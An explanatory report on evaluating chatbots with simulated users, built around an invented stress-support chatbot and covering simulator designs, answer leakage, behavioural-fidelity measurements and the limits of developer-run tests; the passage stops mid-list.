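# Testing conversational AI with simulated users, and the limits of tests run only by the developer

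## The parts of a simulated test

Chatbots and other conversational AI systems are awkward to test because much of what matters about them shows only over a whole conversation. Developers often simulate the user with a second program. They describe an imaginary customer or patient, a language model writes that person's messages, the chatbot answers, and other programs score the transcript. In the benchmark τ-Bench, for instance, one model plays a customer of a shop or an airline while the agent under test deals with the request. τ-Bench is one of the benchmarks covered in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

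Simulated users are older than language models. Balog and Zhai (2024) write in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* that most of the work so far has concerned search engines, with programs that imitate people typing queries and clicking on results. Language models mainly made simulation easier. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* that earlier simulators for recommender systems needed large amounts of user data and worked for only one form of recommendation. A developer can now create a simulated user by writing a paragraph of instructions.

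How well can a simulated user stand in for a person when testing a chatbot? How does it affect the conclusions when the chatbot's developer also wrote the simulated users, chose the scoring and reported the result?

### A fictional developer and a fictional chatbot

All sections use the same invented example. A developer working alone builds a chatbot to support people under stress. To test it, the developer writes ten descriptions of users, such as a student before exams or a nurse coming off night shifts, and runs 50 simulated conversations for each, 500 in total. The simulated user sends 20 messages per conversation, or 10,000 across the whole test.

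The developer then runs a program that labels messages for emotion. It flags distress in 60% of the opening messages (300 of 500) and in 20% of the closing ones (100 of 500). A second program checks the chatbot's replies for harm and finds none. The developer concludes that the chatbot relieves distress and is safe.

### What each part records, and what people infer from it

The *system under test* is the chatbot or agent whose quality or safety someone wants to measure. According to Anthropic's guide, evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the software around it working together. A developer who rewrites the chatbot's instructions or moves it to a newer model therefore has a different system under test.

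A *session* is one conversation from first message to last, whether the user is a person or a program. Ni and colleagues write it as a sequence of turns, C = (c₁, c₂, …, c_T), where each turn pairs a speaker with an utterance. If the stress-support chatbot answers every message, each of its sessions has 40 turns.

A *simulated user* is a program, today usually a language model, that writes the user's side. In the same notation it produces the next utterance u_t by drawing from a probability distribution

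P(u_t | C_{t−1}, Ψ),

where C_{t−1} is the conversation so far and Ψ is what the tester has specified about the user. That specification is the *user profile*: a description of the user's goal, knowledge and style. Because the program draws from a distribution, 50 sessions with one profile can be 50 different conversations. They are still 50 conversations with one described person, and whatever the profile leaves open, the language model fills in. (The next section explains how.) When a simulated user writes "I feel calmer now", the developer has observed that a model produced those words after that profile and those replies. That a stressed person would have felt calmer is an inference.

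An *emotion classifier* is a program that labels a message or a session for signs of an emotion or an emotional need. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) used one that sorts each sentence of a user's messages into anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise or neutral, and they recorded "neutral" whenever the classifier's confidence fell below 75%. Every count of emotions therefore depends on which labels people choose and how confident they require the program to be before a label counts. This classifier has no label for distress, so the fictional developer needs a classifier with other labels, or a rule for which labels add up to distress. In either case, the program labels only the text. People infer the writer's feelings from the label, with an error discussed in its own section below.

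A *grader* is a language model or a rule that scores a finished session or a single reply. Rules suit things a program can check exactly, such as whether a reply contains a crisis line's telephone number. They need little computation and give the same result every time, but they miss acceptable answers in an unexpected form. A language model can apply a written standard such as "the reply does not discourage the user from seeking help", though its scores can vary from run to run, and Anthropic advises calibrating them against human judgement. Both kinds of grader score only the text, so they cannot measure any harm a person later suffers.

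Some testers also have the simulated user score the system. *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) distinguishes simulators that rate the system from those that only generate dialogues for separate evaluation. The stress-support test scores its dialogues separately, so the simulated user can be flawed when the scoring is sound, or the reverse.

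The *log* is the stored record of sessions, whether real or simulated. It comes closest to plain observation, since it holds the words both sides produced and, for an agent that uses software tools, the actions it took. Even a complete log can leave out the result that matters. Anthropic separates the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of things after the session ends. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database, which a tester can check. For the stress-support chatbot, the outcome would be a change in a person, which a tester can't check in a simulated session because the user isn't real.

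### Why developers simulate at all

Despite that gap, there are good reasons to use simulated users. Studies with people are slow, expensive and hard to repeat. Balog and Zhai observe that a participant who has done a task once will not do it the same way again, so each new round needs new participants. If a person takes half an hour to exchange 20 messages with a chatbot, 500 sessions take 250 hours of participants' time, and testing the next version takes another 250. With simulated users, a developer can rerun the same ten profiles overnight.

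Control matters as much as cost. A tester can make a simulated user less patient by changing one line of its profile and keeping the rest, but cannot ask a volunteer to change only their patience. This is partly why *SimLab* (2025), a paper on a platform for such tests, lists control over user behaviour among the main advantages of simulation. Developers can also try a half-finished version without showing it to customers, and work on confidential settings, such as those involving medical records, without handling the real data.

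For a chatbot like the one in the example, the strongest reason to simulate users is probably safety. If an early version answers a suicidal message badly, no suicidal person receives that answer. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026), which tests a decision aid for antidepressants with simulated patients, describes simulation as a controlled, scalable way to evaluate such systems without human trials.

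*The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI* (Balog and Zhai, 2025) argues that a simulator can be useful without being perfect, and that one which copied human behaviour flawlessly in every context would be about as hard to build as human-level AI. In the workflow it describes, simulation is the middle stage. It narrows a large number of possible versions to a promising few, which are then tested with real users. Balog and Zhai add that a developer with only a few versions to compare may do better, in the short term, to run the user study straight away. The fictional developer has only one version and stopped after the simulation, without testing it with real users.

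### Reliability and validity

A measurement is *reliable* if repeating it gives the same answer, and *valid* if it gives the right answer to the question asked. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) link low reliability to random error, which makes results vary between repetitions, and low validity to systematic error, which shifts every result in the same direction. Repeating a measurement reveals random error but not systematic error. For example, a classifier that flagged every message containing the word "tired" would give the same percentage on the same log every time, whether or not that percentage was correct.

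Repeating a simulated test can mean running the classifier again on the same log, having the grader score the same replies again, or generating 500 new sessions from the same profiles. Consistent results from one kind of repetition are not evidence that another kind would give consistent results, and none of these repetitions tests whether the flag marks distress.

*Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) treats the reliability of scores separately from their validity. In its demonstration, an automated judge scored clinical plans for 19 short rheumatology cases twice. Its two alignment scores showed decent reliability, with intraclass correlations of 0.83 and 0.77 between the runs, where 1 means perfect agreement. The paper leaves the question of whether the scores track the quality of the plans, or later harm to patients, to later stages of the work, starting with a comparison against an independent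 panel of experts.

Researchers use the term *construct validity* for the property still in doubt there, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) defines as whether an instrument captures the phenomenon it claims to measure. It helps to see where the capture can fail. Chehbouni and colleagues borrow from political science a path of four steps from an idea to a number. For the stress-support test they might run as follows:

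1. The background concept: everything people mean by "distress".
2. The systematised concept: the definition the developer settles on, perhaps "the writer says they feel overwhelmed or unable to cope".
3. The measure: the classifier, its confidence threshold, and the decision to compare first messages with last ones.
4. The scores: 60% and 20%.

Someone who sees only the scores cannot tell whether the definition was too narrow or the measure failed to capture what was defined. A score can also be valid for one use but not another, so each use needs its own validity evidence, according to NISS's (2015) summary of the revised US standards for educational and psychological testing. A distress classifier that sorts customer complaints well would need separate evidence that it measures relief.

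The validity of simulated users has two parts. *Behavioural fidelity* is how closely they act like real users in the length of their messages, what they disclose, and when they object or give up. *Outcome validity* is how well results with simulated users predict results with real ones. Liu and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, calling the two parts content validity and concurrent validity, and complain that researchers often check only the outcomes. For Balog and Zhai, the ultimate measure of a simulator is whether it predicts how the system performs with real users. If the aim is to choose between two versions, they consider it enough for tests with simulated and real users to rank the versions in the same order.

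A test can rank chatbots correctly even when the fidelity of its simulated users is poor. For example, simulated users might write far tidier sentences than people do, yet whichever of two chatbots does better with them might also do better with people. Results can also be wrong when simulated users closely resemble people. If they matched people in vocabulary, spelling and message length but accepted advice a little more readily, the success rate would be too high, and a comparison of writing style wouldn't reveal the difference.

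*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) describes a fidelity problem that averages can hide. A simulator may improve on average at both covering its task and sounding natural, while each conversation gains one at the expense of the other, so no individual session is fit for use.

Outcome validity is harder to check because it requires the real participants that simulation was meant to replace. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) reports 15 real interview studies (five AI interviewers, three topics each) with 450 human participants, run to test the predictions of its simulated interviewees. The same paper says that such simulations most often lack any validation with real users.

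### Who does the testing

AI researchers sort tests by the tester's relation to the developer. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, describes a spectrum of independence, from *first-party* testing done in-house, through *second-party* testing by contractors, to *third-party* testing by independent outsiders. This report always uses *second-party* in that sense, but the term has a different meaning in industrial standards. The international vocabulary for product testing, reproduced in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), defines a second party as someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a buyer inspecting a delivery.

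Whether an evaluator is first-party or third-party depends on its relation to the model being tested, so one organisation can be both in the same document. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) classified 248 sources published after models' release. Of these, 20 came from model providers that had tested their own model alongside other companies' models. The paper counted the results on a provider's own model as first-party and the rest as third-party.

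*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators of the most advanced models typically start work when a company opts in or when it commissions and pays them. In both cases the company controls the terms, so calling a test "external" doesn't establish how independent it was. In what follows, a *developer-run test* is one that the people who built the system designed, ran, scored and reported, and an *outside test* is one by people who neither built the system nor answer to those who did. A contractor's test may fall between the two. The stress-support test is developer-run in the narrowest sense, because one person filled every role. A later section considers why that might matter even if the person is honest and careful.

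### The claims inside one sentence

The statement "The chatbot relieves distress and is safe" contains at least eleven claims, and most of them could be false while the others are true.

On relief:

- The classifier's flag marks distress, and marks it equally well in opening and closing messages.
- The fall from 300 flagged messages to 100 reflects distress easing within sessions, and not some other difference between the way conversations begin and the way they end.
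- The chatbot's replies brought the fall about, so that it would have been smaller with a worse chatbot or with none.
- Stressed people would respond to those replies much as the simulated users did.
- People whose messages show less distress also feel less of it, and still do some time after the session.
- The ten profiles resemble the people who will use the chatbot.

On safety:

- The grader would have caught a harmful reply if the log had contained one.
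- The grader's criteria cover the harms that matter, including those that build up over many replies or consist in something the chatbot failed to write.
- Finding no harmful reply in 500 sessions means that harmful replies will be rare enough in use.
- The chatbot behaves with the public as it behaved in the test.

On the report itself:

- Another tester, free to choose other profiles, another classifier and another grader, would have reached the same conclusion.

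## How simulated users are built

The stress-support developer had a language model play the user, guided by a paragraph of instructions. Developers of earlier simulated users had to write probabilities and rules for every choice of reply, so their programs show which decisions a prompt leaves to the model.

### Choosing the next act from the last one

In 1997 Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed testing spoken dialogue systems, for example for booking flights, with a statistical model of the caller. The model dealt in *dialogue acts* instead of sentences. A dialogue act is a label for what an utterance does, such as "request the origin city" or "give the origin city: Boston". If a_s is the system's last act and a_u the user's next one, the whole simulated user is a table of probabilities

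P(a_u | a_s).

After each act by the system, the program looks up the matching row and draws a reply.

The table doesn't include what the caller wants, so each reply can fit its question and still contradict an earlier one. *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques for Reinforcement-Learning of Dialogue Management Strategies* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of a simulated caller who is flying from New York and, when asked for a destination, answers New York again. If a tenth of real callers leave from New York, a tenth fly there, and the program draws the two cities separately, about one simulated caller in a hundred will ask for a flight from New York to New York.

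Levin, Eckert and Pieraccini later limited the model to sensible pairs of system and user acts. When the system requested a city, the model needed only the probability that the simulated caller would supply it and the probabilities that the caller would volunteer other details. A designer could now make the caller more or less cooperative, but the caller could still contradict itself because each reply depended only on the system's last turn.

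Other researchers removed the contradictions by giving the simulated user a fixed goal. Pietquin (2004) made the probabilities depend on this goal, as in P(give x | request x, goal). He also counted how often the caller had given each detail, so that repetition could affect the chance of hanging up. In *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Schatzmann, Georgila and Young (2005) had too few recorded dialogues (697) to estimate a separate probability for every city, so they let the model choose the kind of act and took the city from the goal. As a result, a simulated caller who was asked for the same city twice gave the same answer both times.

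### A goal and a stack

Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues (2007), in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, built the goal into a design that researchers still adapt. The state of the simulated user is a pair, S = (A, G). The goal G = (C, R) consists of constraints C, which describe the place the user is looking for, and requests R, the facts the user needs about it. The agenda A is a stack of dialogue acts still to be performed, with the most urgent on top. It works as follows:

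1. At the start, the program turns every constraint into an "inform" act and every request into an "ask" act, and puts "bye" at the bottom.
2. On the user's turn, it takes ("pops") *n* acts off the top, and these make up the user's message. It draws *n* at random, usually a small number.
3. On the system's turn, each item in the system's message can add ("push") an act on top, depending on the goal. An item that violates a constraint, for instance, pushes a correction.
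4. The program then deletes duplicates and any requests that the system has already answered.

In the paper's example, someone wants a central bar that serves beer and needs its name, address and phone number.

| Event | Change | Stack afterwards, top first |
|---|---|---|
| The session starts | Fill from the goal | inform bar, inform beer, inform central, ask name, ask address, ask phone, bye |
| The user asks for a bar serving beer | Pop 2 | inform central, ask name, ask address, ask phone, bye |
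| The system takes this for a wine bar and asks for a price range | Push an answer on price | inform cheap, inform central, ask name, ask address, ask phone, bye |
| (same turn) | Push a correction | correct to beer, inform cheap, inform central, ask name, ask address, ask phone, bye |
| The user insists on beer | Pop 1 | inform cheap, inform central, ask name, ask address, ask phone, bye |
| The system checks that beer is right | Push 1 | confirm, inform cheap, inform central, ask name, ask address, ask phone, bye |
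| The user confirms and asks for something cheap and central | Pop 3 | ask name, ask address, ask phone, bye |
| The system suggests Murphy's on Main Square | Delete 2 answered requests | ask phone, bye |
| The user asks for the phone number | Pop 1 | bye |
| The system gives the number | None | bye |
| The user says goodbye | Pop 1 | empty |

The simulated user makes the correction first and gives its answer about price a turn later, when the system is asking about something else. A table of P(a_u | a_s) can't produce that delay because it stores nothing from earlier turns.

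The preference for a cheap bar was not in the simulated user's original goal. The program added it because the system asked about price. In *Statistical User Simulation with a Hidden Agenda*, Schatzmann, Thomson and Young (2007) describe the rule that the program adds a constraint whenever the system asks about something the goal doesn't mention. A language model also has to invent an answer when a question goes beyond its profile, but there is no written rule to trace that answer to.

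This design can express a consistent request, a correction or a postponed answer. However, it can express only what someone has defined an act for, and it needs a goal that divides into constraints and requests. Simulating a stressed student who plays down a problem, changes the subject and comes back to it would require acts and rules for all three behaviours. Even with these limits, Schatzmann, Thomson and Young estimated that about 1,000 acts and room for eight on the stack allow roughly 10²⁰ possible stacks. To estimate the model from recorded dialogues, they grouped the situations that trigger a push into 20 types and the pushed acts into another 20, which left 400 probabilities.

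The simplification was good enough to be useful for the task of finding a bar. The 2007 agenda paper trained a dialogue system on simulated users with hand-set probabilities, and the system then completed 145 of 160 dialogues with 40 human participants.

### A language model with hidden instructions

A simulated user built with a prompt doesn't need a list of acts. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) describes each simulated customer in a short paragraph and has GPT-4 write the customer's messages. One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. Her description ends with "in debt and sad today, but very brief".

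A session in the shop runs like this:

1. The user model receives the paragraph, which the agent never sees, and writes an opening request.
2. The agent, which has the shop's written policy and a set of software tools, either replies or calls a tool, for example to look up an order. The user model sees the replies but not the tool calls or their results.
3. After each reply, the user model writes the customer's next message, drawing it at random from the likely continuations.
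4. The session ends when the user model writes a stop marker. The agent may take at most 30 actions.
5. A program compares the shop's final database with the expected one and searches the agent's messages for any required information.

For Mei Davis, the only permitted change to the database is the return of the water bottle, with the refund going to her credit card. The agent's messages must also include the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The score is r = r_action × r_output, where each factor is 0 or 1, so the agent fails if either the database or the messages are wrong. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can break the rules and still pass, for example by processing the return without asking the customer to confirm.

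The comparison works only if the instructions lead to a single correct outcome. Yao and colleagues therefore wrote each customer's instructions, ran an agent against them, read the transcript and reworded the instructions until they saw no ambiguity. A typo or an ambiguity in the instructions still caused four of the 40 failed sessions they examined by hand.

Mei Davis's sadness doesn't affect the expected database, but for the stress-support chatbot, the user's state of mind is the outcome. The developer can therefore use the first four steps of the loop but not the fifth.

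A prompted model also has to work out from the transcript alone which requests are still open. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that the simulated user made errors in 40% of the retail sessions they checked, including critical errors in 12%. For a new set of telephone-support tasks, they moved part of the user out of the prompt and into software by giving the user model a simulated phone with 30 functions, such as reading the status bar or switching airplane mode on and off. When the agent asks what the status bar shows, the user model calls the function and reports the result instead of making one up. The error rate on these tasks was 16%, including critical errors in 6%. The tasks differ from the retail ones in other ways, so the phone may not explain the whole improvement.

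A phone has definite settings that software can store. A developer could also store a simulated user's stress as "8 out of 10" and lower the number after every supportive reply, but this would assume that supportive replies reduce stress, when the purpose of the test is to find out whether they do.

### Models trained to write the user's side

Companies train most chat models to be helpful assistants, and this training affects how they play users (the next section covers the measured differences). In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained two models to play users instead. They took 384,336 English conversations between people and ChatGPT, had GPT-4o summarise what each person wanted, and trained the models to predict the person's messages from that summary and the conversation so far. They added a special token after the last reply to teach the models to end conversations.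 The larger model, UserLM-8b, has eight billion parameters.

Naous and colleagues settled on summaries that state a broad goal and leave the wording and details to the model. A tester cannot steer the model towards a task without stating a goal, but a model given every detail mostly repeats the summary.

They also found that starting from a *base* model, trained only to continue text, worked better than starting from a model already trained as an assistant. They compared models by *perplexity*, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 7 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among seven equally likely word pieces. On human messages from a second collection of conversations, not used in training, UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 7.4, compared with 10.3 for their smaller model and 20.8 for the best of the models they had not trained themselves.

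UserLM-8b therefore predicts the wording of real chatbot users much better, but a tester has less control over it because it was trained to follow broad goals, not detailed profiles. If the stress-support developer needs a nurse who mentions her insomnia only when asked, that training does not ensure that the model will wait for the question.

### Combining the stack with a language model

*ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) returned to the agenda to regain that control. A language model first turns the written goal into a profile and a stack of tasks, some with conditions attached ("if the agent refuses a refund, ask for an exchange" would be one). On each turn, a model updates the stack with four operations. PUSH adds a need that has just come up, POP removes one that has been met, MODIFY changes a pending task when its condition applies, and WAIT leaves the stack as it is. A separate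 step then writes the message, drawing on the whole stack but concentrating on the top item.

In the 2007 simulator, hand-set probabilities determined what was pushed onto the stack, and the output was a list of dialogue acts. In ARGUS, a language model chooses the stack operations and writes free text, while ordinary software stores the stack. A request therefore can't be lost just because the conversation is long, but it can be lost if the model pops it too early. Zheng and colleagues warn that mistakes in reading the goal or updating the stack carry over into the messages, because no later step checks for them.

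On the retail tasks, ARGUS broke constraints in its instructions in 21.7% of cases, compared with 39–47% for five other designs, as judged by a language model. Zheng and colleagues treat following instructions as behavioural fidelity, but real people forget requests and change their minds, so a simulated user can follow its instructions more closely without acting more like a person. Following instructions matters most when the test depends on one correct outcome, as in τ-bench, and much less when the aim is to see how a chatbot handles confused users.

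They also write that they have yet to study open-ended conversations without a clear target state. A conversation about stress is one example. "Return the water bottle" can come off the stack once the shop has accepted the return, but it is hard to say which reply should remove "feels overwhelmed".

### Choices that change the result

How the simulated user is built affects the score of the system under test, sometimes by a lot. In the ARGUS experiments, the agent and the large model behind the simulated customer stayed the same. When the customer changed from a plain prompt to the agenda design, the agent's success rate rose from 50.4% to 64.4% on retail tasks and fell from 47.2% to 42.4% on airline tasks. Naous and colleagues had GPT-4o help with coding and mathematics problems. It succeeded 74.6% of the time with a prompted simulated user and 57.4% with UserLM-8b. A success rate is therefore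 hard to interpret without a description of the simulated user.

Test results depend heavily on what the simulated user can access that the system cannot. In τ-bench, the agent cannot see the customer's preferences and the customer cannot see the shop's records, so each must ask the other. In the telephone-support tasks, the customer must look at the phone to learn what is wrong with it. The agents Barres and colleagues tested had success rates about 20 percentage points lower when they had to guide a customer through the repair than when they controlled all the tools themselves. A simulated user that could diagnose the phone without the agent's help would have hidden this weakness.

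The tester also has to decide when the simulated user reveals information. In the agenda simulator, this depends on *n*, the number of acts per message. If *n* is large, the user states the whole request at once and the system needs to ask very little. In a prompt, the tester can only write an instruction such as "mention this only if asked", and the model may ignore it. Zheng and colleagues examined sessions in which the agent had succeeded and found that the simulated user had broken its rules in 48–61% of them with the older designs and in 34% with ARGUS. In many of these sessions, the customer disclosed key information early or gave in when the agent struggled.

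A simulated user also needs a way to decide when to end the session. The agenda simulator leaves when it reaches "bye", τ-bench's customer writes a stop marker, and UserLM-8b learned from real conversations when people stop. Balog and Zhai point out that the system determines which actions a user can take, and with a text chatbot, leaving is always one of them. The stress-support developer removed that action by having every simulated user send exactly 20 messages. A person who found the third reply patronising might close the window, and the log would then end on an irritated message. In the developer's test, the same user sends 17 more messages, and the developer runs the classifier on the last one.

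Finally, the tester chooses which users to simulate and how many of each. Schatzmann, Georgila and Young drew their callers' goals in the proportions found in recorded dialogues. Barres and colleagues assigned their telephone-support tasks at random to a customer who knows the subject, one with little technical knowledge, or one with no description. The stress-support developer ran 50 sessions for each of ten profiles, so each profile makes up a tenth of the result, however common such people are among the chatbot's users. Suppose 40 of the 100 distressed closing messages came from the nurse's 50 sessions and 60 from the other 450. If half of the real users resembled the nurse, the expected share would be 0.5 × 40/50 + 0.5 × 60/450, or about 47% instead of 20%. The difference would remain even if every simulated user behaved exactly like the person described.

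### Answer leakage

The simulated user often holds the information that the system is supposed to discover. *Answer leakage* happens when the simulated user, or other material in the test, gives that information away, so the system scores well without having discovered it.

*How Reliable is Your Simulator?* (Zhu, Huang and Sang, 2024) examines iEvaLM, a test of systems that recommend films through conversation. A language model plays someone looking for a particular film, and its prompt contains the title. The system succeeds if the film appears among its recommendations. The paper reports that the simulated user sometimes named the film. In other cases, the title was already in the earlier human conversation that the test supplied as background.

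They recalculated the scores without the successes that involved a leak. On one set of film conversations, the accuracy of ChatGPT's first recommendation fell from 22.0% to 4.4%. The ranking of the systems also changed. KBRD, an older system, had placed the right film in its top ten 22.9% of the time, compared with 19.0% for its rival BARCOR. Without the leaks, KBRD scored 14.3% and BARCOR 18.7%, although KBRD kept a small lead for the top fifty. The corrected figures are probably too low, since some of the excluded sessions might have succeeded without the leak. Even so, a developer who used the original scores to choose between the two for a top-ten list would have picked the wrong one.

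To fix this, they took the title out of the simulated user's prompt. Until the system recommends the right film, the simulated user is given only the film's attributes, such as the genre or the director. This stops it from naming the film, but does not remove titles from the supplied background conversations. *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) still lists leakage among the main challenges for prompted simulated users. It describes a related form, in which simulated users repeat titles word for word from the viewing history in their profiles.

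In the stress-support test, leakage could hide a dangerous failure. Suppose one profile describes a student who has thought about suicide but will admit it only if asked directly, and the developer wants to know whether the chatbot asks. If the simulated student mentions the thoughts in the first message, the chatbot can pass by responding with a crisis line, and the developer doesn't learn whether it would have asked a student who kept quiet. The developer can look for leakage by checking in each session's log whether the hidden fact appears before the chatbot asks about it.

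## How simulated users behave differently from people

Researchers measure behavioural fidelity by giving people and simulated users the same kind of task and comparing what they write. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) used planning tasks such as organising a trip or choosing a gift. They collected 2,124 sessions from 146 people and 1,856 from simulated users, and used GPT-4o to label the users' behaviour.

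| | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with a polite tone | 4.7% | 99.8% |
| Sessions with only positive feedback to the assistant | 25.1% | 99.6% |
| Sessions in which the user promises to follow the advice | 13.6% | 95.6% |
| Average length of a user message, in tokens (word pieces) | 37 | 178 |

The people talked to several different assistants, while the simulated users talked only to GPT models. This difference seems unlikely to explain gaps this large.

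### People in the simulator's place

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people take the place of the simulated customer in 165 tasks from τ-bench, the customer-service test described in the previous section. Each person read a customer's instructions and then chatted with an agent that ran on GPT-5.2. Three separate groups covered all the tasks, so the results also show how much one group of people differs from another. Then 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent.

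Zhou and colleagues compared behaviour on four dimensions:

- *Communication style* covers the length of messages, politeness, repetition and bare acknowledgements such as "ok".
- *Information pattern* covers how much the user reveals per message, and how early.
- *Clarification* covers hedging, certainty, questions and objections such as "you already asked".
- *Error reaction* covers frustration, accusations and changes of plan.

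A program counts each behaviour by matching words and patterns. If M is the simulated users' average on some measure and H is the average for people, the score for that measure is the Dice coefficient

Dice = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H).

The score is 100 when the two averages are equal and 0 when only one of them is zero. For example, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's, for a score of 100 × 2 × 1.0 / (29.0 + 1.0), or about 7. Polite wording appeared in 15.3% of people's messages and 49.0% of GPT-4o's, for a score of 48. The score depends only on the ratio of the two averages, so 1% against 2% scores the same as 40% against 80%, and a small difference in a rare behaviour can lower a simulator's score a lot.

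One task was to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, a ZIP code and, if possible, the order number, the person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o wrote "Sure! My name is Daiki Johnson and my ZIP code is 80273" and said it didn't remember the order number. The person needed eight turns to finish and GPT-4o needed three.

In another task, the agent looked up the wrong flight reservation. The person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o, as the simulated user, apologised and asked the agent to add three bags to a reservation the agent had just said was for a different trip. Zhou and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often this happens.

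Some simulated users hedge more than people do, and others hedge less. As a simulated user, GPT-4o hedged in 14.6% of its messages, twice the human rate of 7.3%. UserLM-8b, which Naous and colleagues trained to write users' messages, hedged in only 3.0%. It also sounded certain in 10.6% of its messages, compared with 1.0% for people.

### The combined index

The *User-Sim Index* (USI) averages the four dimensions with two other scores:

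USI = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval] / 6.

D1 to D4 are the average Dice scores for the four dimensions. ECE, which the next section explains, is the calibration error, the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and with real users. Eval measures how closely a model's ratings of the agent match people's. The table gives results for people, the best simulator and a few other simulators.

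| User | Style | Information | Clarification | Error reaction | Ratings | Calibration error | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 73.7 | 0.111 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 0.172 | 73.5 |
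| UserLM-8b | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 0.140 | 62.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 32.6 | 71.9 | 46.6 | 44.9 | 73.4 | 0.139 | 59.2 |

The realistic ceiling on the index is 92.7, because groups of people also differ from one another. The best simulator falls well short, mostly in style. A developer who needs simulated users that object to mistakes would learn more from the error-reaction column than from the index, since UserLM-8b scores quite well in that column despite a poor overall score.

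Zhou and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the error-reaction score. The program counts signs of frustration in all messages, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake, so a simulated user that complains at the wrong moments can still score well. The people were also playing a role, and someone who pretends to need a refund is probably calmer than someone who needs one, so the real gap in frustration may be larger than the measured one.

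### Stronger models and better prompts

These differences have not consistently shrunk as models have improved. The index tended to rise in the GPT family, from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. But Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, well below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest score of the six Claude models.

A likely reason simulated users differ from people is that the models playing them were trained as assistants, and most customers are less clear, complete and courteous than a good assistant. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) cites several studies in which base models, which have not had this training, behaved more like people.

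Newer models share at least one of the faults, which is revealing too much in the first message. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, people revealed 56% of what they wanted in their first message, while GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, when prompted to act as users, revealed much more. A third of people's messages contained only information they had already given.

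Zhou and colleagues tried to fix the problem with a better prompt. On 50 tasks, they told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors.

| Measure | People | Usual prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages with hedging | 6% | 7% | 13% |
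| Messages with a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages with emotional language | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The new prompt improved politeness and the pace of disclosure but made the index worse overall, and emotional language became rarer despite an instruction to express frustration. The test covered only one prompt and one model, so another prompt might work better. A developer who writes "be impatient" in a profile should still check the log to see whether the simulated user acted impatient.

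### Ratings by simulated users

After each session, the people filled in a survey about the agent, and language models rated the same sessions. GPT-5.1 gave much higher ratings than the people did on most questions about quality. On whether the agent felt human-like, with "no", "partially" and "yes" as options, its ratings averaged 1.11 steps higher, more than half the scale. On willingness to use the agent again, they were 0.83 steps higher on a five-step scale. Its ratings were slightly lower than people's on whether the agent had completed the task.

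Wang and colleagues had simulated users rate their own sessions. The simulated users gave the assistant's level of detail 1.997 out of 2, while people rating their own sessions gave it 1.651. Human raters who read the simulated sessions gave 1.873, so part of the difference comes from the simulated users' lenient rating. If the stress-support developer ended each session by asking the simulated user whether the chat had helped, a high score would be weak evidence that it had.

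### Comparing populations instead of averages

The Dice score compares averages, so it can be high even when individual simulated users behave unlike real people. Suppose a fifth of people are polite in every message and the rest never are. If every simulated user were polite in a fifth of its messages, the average would be the same and the simulator would score 100 on politeness, though none of the people behave that way.

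Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compare whole populations. They took real conversations about coding and writing from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals. Their method has four steps:

1. *Describe.* A language model describes the user's behaviour in each session, including how the user makes requests, responds to the assistant and gives background information.
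2. *Embed.* A second model turns each description into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers.
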